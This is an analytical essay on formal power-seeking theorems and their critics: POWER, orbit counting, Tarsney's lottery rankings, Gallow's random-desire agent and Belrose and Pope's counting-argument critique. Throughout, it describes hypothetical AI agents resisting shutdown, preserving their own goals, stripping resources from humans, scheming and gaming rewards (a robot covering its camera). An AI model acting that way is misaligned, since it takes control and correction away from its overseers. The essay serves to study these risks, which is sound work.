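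Turner later found a stronger bound, which a follow-up post on TurnTrout explains with the waiting game. Whenever candy has strictly the best reward of the three end states, we can swap it with chocolate or with hug. The two swaps produce different reward functions, and both favor waiting. At least twice as many reward functions therefore favor waiting as favor candy, and waiting is optimal for at least 2/3 of every orbit. Roughly, if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, it is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. The post gives the example of an environment with 10⁵³ ways to go on living and one way to die, where the fraction is almost 1. The published theorems guarantee only half, and anyone who wants the higher figure must justify counting that many separate options.

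We also can't combine the comparisons into one ranking. C has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions, and B has at least as much as A for most distributions, but Turner and colleagues warn that these may not be the same distributions. If six members of a ten-member orbit support the first comparison and six support the second, as few as two might support both.

The long-run theorem is about where an agent ends up and doesn't restrict the route it takes. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could stand idle forever in the middle of a room. By the corollary, robots that maximize average reward tend not to stay in that spot, but they may still walk through it. Shutdown is different because the robot can't pass through shutdown on the way to somewhere else.

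The action that leads to more POWER may not be the one that tends to be optimal. In one environment that Turner and colleagues analyze, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. On AXRP, Turner compared this kind of case to being able to teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. Using a step to upgrade the teleporter would increase your power a little, but it would waste time for most destinations. The action that leads to more POWER does tend to be optimal when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and its set contains a copy of the other.

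The long-run optimality results apply to agents that maximize average reward. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect the optimality results with discount rates just below 1. They also wrote that they did not yet understand when a POWER-seeking agent tends to take power from others.

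### The choices behind the results

To apply these results to an AI system, someone has to accept a series of modeling choices:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The modeler decides which differences in the world count as different states. Rewards depend on the current state alone, not on the action the agent takes or on how it got there.
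- Any state can receive any reward. If a reward function is possible, so is every rearrangement of it, even one that no designer could easily write down.
- Every member of an orbit counts equally, however likely or unlikely people are to give an AI system that goal.
- The agent discounts later rewards at a constant rate or, in the results about shutdown, maximizes its average reward.
- The formal measure of power is the average of what an agent could achieve under many different goals if it acted optimally for each one.
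- Shutdown is a terminal state with a reward of its own.
- The symmetries are exact. A swap has to reproduce the probabilities of moving between states, not just come close.
- Other people and machines appear only as fixed parts of the environment. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, the opponent's replies are part of the rules for what happens next.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, an assumption that Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped.

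## What the formal measure of power captures

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues could have called this quantity "average attainable reward" without changing the mathematics, and that name would probably have alarmed fewer readers.

The claim about shutdown follows from Corollary 6.14, which concerns how many reward functions make each long-run outcome optimal and does not use POWER. Someone who rejects the definition of POWER can therefore still accept that most reward functions in these models favor avoiding a terminal state. The definition matters for the further claim that an agent that avoids such a state is seeking power.

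### Reasons for calling it power

Turner and colleagues take their definition of power from philosophy, citing a 2019 book by Faridun Sattarov for the dispositional view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a state's optimal value measures how well an agent could achieve one goal from that state, so averaging over goals measures the agent's ability to achieve a range of them. On AXRP, Turner added that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power". Like the paper's remarks about money and physical restraint, this is evidence about how people use a word that they mostly apply to other people.

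Two formal properties also support the definition, because they fit the ordinary idea of power and hold for any agent in an MDP. First, POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, and it reaches this maximum if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there. Second, if the agent can move in either direction between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount rate of 0.99 that is 0.01, so a patient agent hardly gains or loses POWER by doing something it can immediately undo.

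Turner came to the quantity through an engineering problem, which gives a reason to care about it that has little to do with human power. In an earlier paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, he gave simulated agents a task and penalized actions according to how much they changed the agent's ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing. Random reward functions stood in for the other goals. In one test, the penalty discouraged the agent from irreversibly pushing a box into a corner when it could take a slightly longer path around it. In another, the agent would be shut down unless it intervened. With only its original reward, it intervened, but at many penalty levels it let the shutdown happen, because staying on would have increased its abilities, which was penalized.

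Nobody chose those random goals to resemble human ones, so these experiments are better evidence that the quantity matters for machines than a French verb is. But the environments were tiny, and Turner said on AXRP that he couldn't formally explain at the time why the penalty worked. He began the research on power partly to find an explanation.

### Comparison with empowerment

Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment, an older measure from work by Christoph Salge and others. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe n steps later. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about at that step.

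Appendix A of the paper gives cases where empowerment seems wrong as a measure of power. In one environment, empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. In two others, the agent has equal empowerment at every horizon, although it has more control in one.

Two restaurants illustrate the second problem. At each, an agent eats one of two main courses, then one of two desserts, and stays with the dessert forever. The first restaurant pairs each main course with a different dessert, while the second lets the agent combine them freely. At both restaurants, the agent has two possible states after one step and two at every later step, so its empowerment is the same. But only the second always lets it have both its favorite main course and its favorite dessert. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.5, the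 agent's POWER before ordering is about 0.62 at the first restaurant and 0.67 at the second.

The intuition that free choice gives more control relies on the main course being worth something, though it doesn't seem to rely on picturing a human diner. As γ approaches 1, only the dessert matters, and the agent's POWER approaches 2/3 at both restaurants. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repair empowerment, perhaps by measuring influence over whole sequences of states. They prefer POWER because it uses optimal value, which suits MDPs. This reason rests on mathematical convenience rather than a likeness to people.

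### Power to act and power over people

The word "power" can mean the ability to do things or control over others. POWER measures only the first. An agent could gain POWER by learning a language or finding a shortcut without anyone losing anything.

Tarsney makes the point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend can therefore bring about any order, so they all have complete power over the pizza at once. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

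The earlier work on penalties shows that whether an agent's power is a concern depends on who controls the agent. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that when a robot breaks a vase, the trouble is that the owner can no longer use the vase, not that the robot can't. Turner replied that a person's abilities are hard to quantify, but that as long as people can still correct the robot, its ability to do the right thing limits how much they can lose. In that setting, people want the robot to keep its abilities. The theorems about power-seeking use the same formula for POWER, but there the same kind of ability is a warning sign, because the worry is that people can't correct the agent.

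Turner studied power in connection with AI risk because a system that optimizes a flawed version of what we want might take control of the future away from humans. Such a system will do worse than we hoped, but he didn't think this explained why it would do so badly that everyone dies. He saw power-seeking as a large part of the missing explanation.

The theorems don't establish that an agent that seeks POWER also seeks power over us. POWER measures only the agent's own abilities, so a reader who draws that conclusion is relying on the ordinary meaning of the word "power". Turner and colleagues admit that they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also cite game experiments in which an agent that minimized a human player's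 empowerment acted as an adversary, and others in which maximizing it made the agent helpful. Unlike POWER, the objectives in those experiments include the human's abilities.

### Whether agents seek POWER by definition

If power is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem trivial that agents with goals would seek it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness easy to prove and therefore uninteresting.

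One of Turner's early results was somewhat circular. It divided a state's POWER among the routes available from that state, giving each route a share that depended partly on how often it was optimal. According to the theorem, a set of routes that contributed much more POWER than another must also be optimal more often. But calculating the contributions required already knowing how often each route was optimal. After Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with his interpretation, Turner conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that the relationship was "a bit tautological".

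The published theorems avoid this problem, because we can check whether one set of routes contains a copy of another without knowing which routes are optimal. The teleporter example also showed that it isn't true by definition that an optimal agent takes the action leading to the most POWER. The post that contains Turner's concession gives a similar example, which Shah suggested. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or you can go to trade school and then either take up a third career or go to college.

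Suppose that only the careers have rewards, that these are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that γ is very close to 1:

- From trade school you can reach all three careers, so its POWER is close to the average of the largest of three rewards, which is 3/4.
- From college you can reach two careers, so its POWER is close to 2/3.
- Each career is equally likely to be the best. For two of the three, trade school only delays you, so going straight to college is optimal with probability close to 2/3 and trade school with probability close to 1/3.

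The abstract environment described earlier, from Appendix B of the paper, gives the same figures. Turner and colleagues also show there that one action leads to more POWER for most distributions, in the orbit sense, yet does not tend to be optimal, so the mismatch doesn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution. They explain that POWER depends on the mean optimal value across goals, while optimality probability is more like a median. An extra option that greatly helps a minority of goals can raise the mean even if a different action is better for most goals.

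This answers the charge of circularity, but it also rules out the simpler theorem Turner had wanted to prove, that agents seek whichever future states have the most resources or power. The college example shows that this is false in general, because a powerful state may be too far out of the way. Anyone arguing that an AI system will seek power therefore has to consider where the system starts and how far out of its way it would have to go.

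### The winning lottery ticket

Some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket. An optimal policy for getting rich would include that sequence, so under POWER you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix C that this sounds wrong.

They analyze a similar problem in an environment with an astronomical number of actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. If each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the left state has a long-run POWER of 2/3, because an optimal agent can choose the better of two end states, and the right state has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can choose the best of three.

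An agent that has to learn by trial and error would soon find both end states on the left, but on the right it would almost certainly find only the fifth. For this agent, the left is worth 2/3 on average and the right only 1/2, so POWER ranks the two states in the wrong order.

Turner and colleagues propose a modified measure that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. From the starting state, an agent that acts at random has a modified POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 if the agent learns to reach every end state except the two hidden ones, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach those two as well. An agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state.

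When people say what someone can do, they usually take into account what that person knows. The original measure leaves this out, so it is less like the human notion of power here, and worse as a result. The modified measure includes it, but calculating that measure requires knowing what a particular agent would do for each possible goal. The main theorems use the original measure, which makes them more general, but they don't distinguish between an available action and one that the agent could find.

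### A model of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources instead of averaging over goals. It divides a universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns resources to the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require certain resources, and actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state.

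A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns every resource it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example if they eventually repay the energy spent on them. The theorems say when an agent will extract resources from a region:

- If the agent doesn't care about the region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
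- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- The second result holds even if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X, and it spends a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

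Suppose humans live in a region of three 1s, a second region has three 0s, and the agent cares only about the second. It can finish with three 1s there if it burns all three human bits, but with only one if it leaves the humans alone, because it must then burn one of its own bits to change another. Now suppose it values a 1 in the human region at 0.8 of a 1 in its own. Its best plan is to burn one human bit, which gives a total value of 3.6, compared with 3.4 for burning none and 3 for burning all three. If it values human bits more than its own, it leaves them alone.

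Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. Their model assumes that resources can only add to what the agent can do, so the agent unsurprisingly takes them when getting them uses up little of what it already has. A resource can be anything that makes an action available, including technology, so the assumption doesn't come from human greed. They also give a physical reason to think Earth would be worth stripping. They estimate that each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. An engineer could check those figures and compare them with the energy needed for extraction.

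Their model comes closer than POWER to describing harm to people, because people can occupy one of its regions. But the harm depends on how little the agent cares about that region. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) compares complete indifference to his treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he doesn't care about their welfare. The argument for catastrophe, however, is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including many that do care about people.

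### When power can't rank the options

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree that branches at choices and chance events and ends in final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. This approach does not require regions or rewards collected over time.

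To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a high utility, no kind of utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally. He then considers four meanings of "wider" and works out how such an agent would choose between two situations, A and B:

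| Why A gives more power than B | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so A lets the agent improve a little on any of them | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers a relabeled copy of B's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose A |
| A relabeled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's range | More likely to choose A |

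Survival usually gives an agent more power in the first sense. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from as well. This argument assumes that the agent can do nothing without penalty, but it doesn't assume that the agent fears death.

Tarsney accepts that the first two results are fairly elementary but doesn't think they are empty. They imply, for example, that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome in order to reach a more powerful position. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so they may fit none of the four definitions.

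He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. His example has four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might give a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest. It prefers the first situation, where it can expect a utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It prefers the second situation, where it can expect 1/2 rather than 1/3. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose the first or the second situation depends on how common each type of agent is, and we can't infer that from ignorance about goals.

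POWER gives every state a number only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions. Tarsney's result shows that a better formula wouldn't remove the need for this choice. To compare situations like these, we need to know something about how the agents got their goals.

### From open options to taking control

Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity, whereas the theorems by Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks the theorems mainly help to answer a later question, whether people could switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, and not whether an agent would try.

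Thorstad considers closing the gap by arguing that an agent that wants to keep its options open might need as many resources as possible, partly to stop humans from closing those options off. But he cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could also remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent might value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

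One could also argue that the agents seek power, and that this is already the problem. Thorstad replies that power here means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which might be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In his 2024 paper, he notes that by this definition an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. He also borrows three meanings of human disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: being subject to illegitimate power, losing the ability to build flourishing lives, and losing influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The theorems don't show that any of these is likely.

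Thorstad is right that the theorems don't imply catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power. But the shutdown result applies even to agents that don't want to disempower people, such as one whose goal is to drink green tea. If such an agent resisted its off switch, people would lose some control over it, which would be a real loss of human power, although far from a catastrophe.

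The best reply to Thorstad comes from Tarsney's discussion of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximizes expected utility could not be in a better position than this, so there is no need to rank different kinds of power. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an AI system had a good chance of getting it, had a goal that people opposed and wouldn't defer to them, it could succeed only if they were unable to stop it. For such a system, getting the widest range of options would mean disempowering humanity.

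This reply depends on three facts that don't follow from the definition of power: that the system could get that much power, that the downsides of trying wouldn't be too great, and that its goals conflict with ours. Tarsney points out that in a world with many competing agents, like the present one, seeking power is usually risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He also thinks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would be very bad for it.

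## Counting reward functions: from "most goals" to a likely goal

The theorems describe what is optimal for most reward functions, but a robot has only one. To predict what it will do, we need to know how likely it is to have one of the many goals that favor keeping options open. To address this, Turner and colleagues first assumed a particular kind of random goal, and later counted rearrangements of goals.

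### Rewards that treat every state alike

In early versions of their paper, Turner and colleagues assumed that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. Independent means that knowing one state's reward doesn't help us predict the others. Identically distributed means that the same odds apply to every state. If candy has a 10% chance of a reward above 0.9, so do chocolate and the hug. Turner and colleagues treated the distribution as our prior beliefs about the agent's goal. The even spread between 0 and 1 that we used for the waiting game is the maximum-entropy case, which assumes as little as possible about the rewards except that they lie in that range.

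Under this assumption, relabeling the states doesn't change any probabilities, so one action can be more likely to be optimal than another only because of where it leads. But the layout of the environment doesn't always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues analyze, two actions are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are evenly spread. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² rather than x, one of the actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is about 54% when γ is 0.5.

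Turner and colleagues used the same skewed distribution in the earlier environment where an agent can go up to a state without choices or right along a longer path to two end states. They wrote that when γ is 0.12, going up is optimal about 91% of the time.

That figure appears to be a mistake, although the example still works. After rescaling, going up is worth u, the reward for the upper state. Going right is worth

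0.88a + 0.1056b + 0.0144m,

where a and b are the rewards for the two states on the way and m is the larger of the two end-state rewards. The chance that u is greater than a number x is 1 − x². The chance that going up is optimal is therefore 1 minus the average of the square of this sum, which comes to about 51%. Even if b and m were always 0, it would be only about 61%.

With evenly spread rewards, going up is optimal slightly less than half the time. The change is small, but it reverses which action is more likely to be optimal. Knowing that a goal is random, even with the same odds for every state, isn't enough to predict that action. We also need to know how common high rewards are.

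### What the vote leaves open

The 2021 version instead compares each distribution with its rearrangements, which together make up its orbit. Turner and colleagues describe this comparison as a vote. They can now state their theorems without choosing a distribution, but anyone who wants to predict an agent's behavior still has to choose one.

Suppose an agent in the waiting game cares only about where it ends up, and exactly one end state has a reward. The reward is on candy with probability 0.8, on chocolate with probability 0.1 and on the hug with probability 0.1. Taking the candy is therefore optimal 80% of the time. But we can rearrange these probabilities among the end states in three ways:

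| Where the 0.8 goes | Candy is optimal | Waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Candy | 80% | 20% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Hug | 10% | 90% |

Orbit members that favor waiting outnumber those that favor candy by two to one. If we also let the probabilities move to the start and wait states, the orbit has 30 members, of which 18 favor waiting, 8 favor candy and 4 are ties. The theorem is correct, but a bet that this agent would wait would still lose four times out of five.

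Suppose we treat the vote in the table as a forecast and think that each of the three arrangements is equally likely to be the true one. Candy, chocolate and the hug then each have an average probability of 1/3, so we are back to treating every end state alike. The same thing happens with any orbit, because giving its members equal weight produces a distribution that stays the same when we relabel the states. The published theorems don't assume that rewards are identically distributed, but a forecast that weights the orbit equally brings that assumption back. It doesn't bring back independence, since a reward on candy in this example rules out a reward on chocolate.

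Turner and colleagues acknowledge the equal weighting in a footnote, where they write that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. In their discussion, they write that "in the absence of prior information" we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Even so, they argue, reward functions that don't encourage power-seeking may be hard to specify.

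### From "most" to "likely"

A forecast made without prior information usually relies on the principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The general form of the reasoning, according to the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that when we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

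The standard objection is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and we know nothing else about them. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a meter is 1/2. Such a cube has a volume of less than 1/8 of a cubic meter, so if we treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is 1/8, even though we know the same facts about the factory.

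Goals raise the same problem. Suppose we know nothing about the agent in the waiting game. If we give each of the three end states a 1/3 probability of being its favorite, the agent waits with probability 2/3. If we instead give equal probabilities to its favorite being available now and being available only after waiting, it waits with probability 1/2.

A defender of equal weighting could reply that an orbit differs from the cubes because, once we have a list of states, the orbit of a reward function has a definite number of members. Equal weighting is also the only weighting that stays the same under every relabeling of the states so, on this view, we should use it if our evidence gives us no reason to distinguish between states.

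This is a good argument for someone who knows only that the states have labels. But with a real robot, we also know which state is the study and which is off, and we may know that a company built the robot to clean the study. Relabeling the states discards this knowledge.

Counting goals is still useful because anyone who expects an AI system to be an exception has to explain why exceptional goals are more likely than their rearrangements. The symmetry of the environment gives no reason to expect them. For most products, the obvious explanation is that somebody designed them.

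### Whether the goals could easily have been different

Thorstad has two objections to the step from counting goals to predicting behavior. In his 2026 paper, he argues that rearrangements of an agent's values across states are "motivationally inert", meaning they tell us little about how the agent will behave. He uses an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. His agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to two states in the left room, 1 to two states in the right room, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts itself down, but if we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand states, it goes right instead.

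In this example, there are 1,680 ways to assign these values to the eight states. If the agent cares only about the long run, shutdown is the single best outcome in 321 of them, or about 19%. Thorstad describes such results as claims about "most involutions", which are rearrangements that only swap states in pairs. The count actually includes every rearrangement, but this doesn't affect the objection, because an agent acts on the particular values it has.

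Thorstad (2024) considers whether the count could matter in some other way. Thorstad points out that if an agent is unsure about its reward, its beliefs already include that uncertainty, so it has no reason to consult a rearranged version of them when it makes a decision. The count must instead concern how the agent came to be. On this reading, the designers or the training environment could easily have been different enough to give the agent a rearranged goal.

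He illustrates his doubt with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values. He then adds blackmailing and murdering her to the options. A crime now has the highest value in three quarters of the possible rearrangements, up from half, but he is no more likely to commit one.

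The example shows that a count of possible values isn't a probability. But Thorstad is a human raised by other humans, so his example doesn't tell us how narrowly training limits a machine's values. He argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but his 2024 paper distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it, and a system could reach this conclusion without acting on it. Thorstad says that anyone who claims AI systems will lack moral motivation must argue for it, but so must anyone who assumes they will have it.

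Thorstad's other objection is that the theorems are "designer-neutral". They assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Without those choices, he argues, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment. Turner and colleagues replied that good goals may be hard to specify, but Thorstad says this "must be argued for, not assumed".

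Whether shutdown is optimal can depend mostly on the designers. Suppose an environment has 100 end states, one of which is shutdown, and the designers want shutdown to be optimal. They succeed with probability p. If they fail, the agent gets a random rearrangement of 100 different rewards. Overall, shutdown is optimal with probability p + (1 − p)/100. This is 0.901 if p is 0.9, and 0.109 if p is 0.1. Both results are close to p, and we can't find p by counting rearrangements.

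Thorstad himself gives evidence that designers make mistakes. He describes an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Turner and colleagues are therefore right that specifying a good goal can be hard. It is easy to write a reward function that rewards a robot only for being off, but designers usually need one that also gets the robot to do useful work.

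In the tomato example, though, the designers rewarded something closely related to what they wanted, not a random rearrangement of it, and the agent found a case where it could get the reward without doing what they wanted. If most mistakes are like this, we need to know how often such near misses make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Counting across an orbit gives each near miss the same weight as a goal that no designer would ever write down.

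### What randomly drawn desires favor

We can also accept random goals for the sake of argument and ask what follows. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, does this for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Her desires assign a number to each possible world, which is a complete history of everything that happens, and she maximizes expected utility. Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty:

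- We expect Sia to value every world equally on average.
- For each world, values above and below that average are equally likely.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But when she has three or more to choose from, they need not all be equally likely to be her favorite, and Gallow finds three biases.

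The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. Here Gallow also assumes that our uncertainty about how much Sia values each world follows the same bell curve. Suppose Sia has three acts, each leading to different worlds. One is certain to lead to a single world, and each of the others could lead to either of two equally likely worlds. The value of an uncertain act is the average of two worlds' values, so it is less likely than the value of a single world to be extremely high or low. The certain act is therefore best about 37% of the time, and each uncertain act is best about 32% of the time.

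Sia also has some tendency to preserve her own desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep her current desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first prize. If the three possible outcomes are equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them. Gallow accepts that this tendency could make her unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change her desires.

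The remaining bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days and can either take that day's prize or wait for the next one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This extends the result of the waiting game to more end states, so Gallow's findings partly support those of Turner and colleagues.

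Gallow denies that a preference for choices is the same as a preference for survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if all else is equal and her desires are random, Sia is more likely to risk her life on the first turn. Keeping options open can therefore protect an agent or endanger it, depending on which actions lead to more options.

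The biases can also be too weak to make anything likely. Gallow notes that people who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but nobody should expect them to pick 500,000,000. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to gardening without being at all likely to do either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

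### Objections to Gallow's model

One commenter on an earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, argued that comparing two plans is the wrong test. In the commenter's example, an agent can make a million small changes to the world, but it can also spend its first step improving its technology, which makes all its later changes ten times larger. A given plan that starts with technology may be no more likely than not to beat a given plan that doesn't. But almost all the best plans could still start with technology, because larger changes let the agent come closer to what it wants.

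The five-prize example shows that this is possible. In any pair of prizes, each is equally likely to be preferred, but four of the five require waiting. Gallow replied that two biases compete in the commenter's case. More plans may begin by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The commenter answered that better technology would still help even if we removed both effects by making the world predictable and keeping the number of actions the same.

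Gallow's result about pairs of plans therefore leaves open whether gaining resources is more likely than not gaining them. Answering that requires comparing all the plans that begin by gaining resources with all the plans that don't. The outcome depends on what resources can do in the situation, as it did in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model.

Other commenters objected to independence, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. If two histories differ only in the position of a grain of sand and Sia loves one, we should expect her to love the other, but under Gallow's assumptions we would learn nothing about how she values it.

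This also affects the vote. Suppose we know that an agent in the waiting game always values chocolate and the hug equally, while its reward for candy is drawn independently from the same distribution. Waiting then gives it two ways to get the same value, so if only the end state matters, waiting and taking the candy are each optimal half the time.

The vote still favors waiting overall. Rearranging the distribution produces one version in which candy and chocolate always have the same value, and another in which candy and the hug do. Waiting is always optimal in both, though it sometimes ties with candy. But we knew only that the agent values chocolate and the hug equally. The other two versions count toward the vote even though they replace what we know with something we have no reason to believe.

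### Counting arguments and neural networks

A related dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system deceives people into thinking it shares their interests while it plans to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. Schemers could have many different goals, whereas non-schemers must have benign ones, so there seem to be more possible schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tries to debunk this argument.

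They compared it with a counting argument for overfitting, where a neural network learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. Suppose a network has learned the answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to answer the new questions, and only one gets them all right. If each way were equally likely, we would expect the network to get five right on average, however well it had done in training. In practice, trained networks often do far better on new examples because training favors some ways of answering over others, which the count doesn't reflect.

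Some people who replied to the essay agreed that a strict counting argument is very weak because it treats all goals as equally likely. They distinguished it from a looser version whose only premises are that many goals would lead to scheming and that we have no clear reason to expect training to avoid them. But the looser version is also weak evidence if similar reasoning would lead us to expect overfitting that doesn't happen.

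Another reply was that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers have spent years finding methods that work. Before those methods existed, someone who counted the possibilities might have been right to expect overfitting, and researchers may not yet have equally good methods for preventing scheming. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the overfitting example, but it also implies that the training method, rather than the count, determines what happens.

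Belrose and Pope's criticism applies to anyone who uses the power-seeking theorems' count of rearrangements to forecast what training will produce. It doesn't refute the theorems themselves, which count the rearrangements correctly and don't cover how often training produces each one. Still, their title goes a little too far. If two goals would earn exactly the same reward throughout training, the rewards give us no reason to expect one rather than the other. In that case, knowing how many such goals there are, and how many of them are dangerous, gives us at least a reason for caution.

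Even then, the goals may not be equally likely. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that also developed a goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent had learned something close to what its designers wanted, though not exactly that.

### Equal weights as a stand-in for ignorance

Equal weighting doesn't hide an analogy in the sense defined earlier, because it isn't based on a likeness to people or any other familiar agent. One reason people use it is to avoid such analogies. Gallow warns that if we tested instrumental convergence on a few desires that came to mind, we would be projecting human-like desires onto an alien intelligence, so he draws Sia's desires at random.

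But avoiding a comparison with humans doesn't give us information about machines. Equal weights usually represent the forecaster's ignorance, though they could sometimes describe the machine's work. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives a series of tasks from a known distribution, with free time between them. Its best plan is to use that time to move wherever it can expect to do best on the next task. If a warehouse sends a robot to every shelf equally often, equal weights describe the robot's work, and the manager can check them against past orders, but we have no such record of the goals of future AI systems.

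As a forecast, equal weighting fails the redescription test, because the probabilities change when we divide the same goals differently. It does better on whether observation could prove it wrong, since researchers can train many systems and measure how often they end up with goals that favor keeping options open. We should trust that measured frequency over the count if the two differ.

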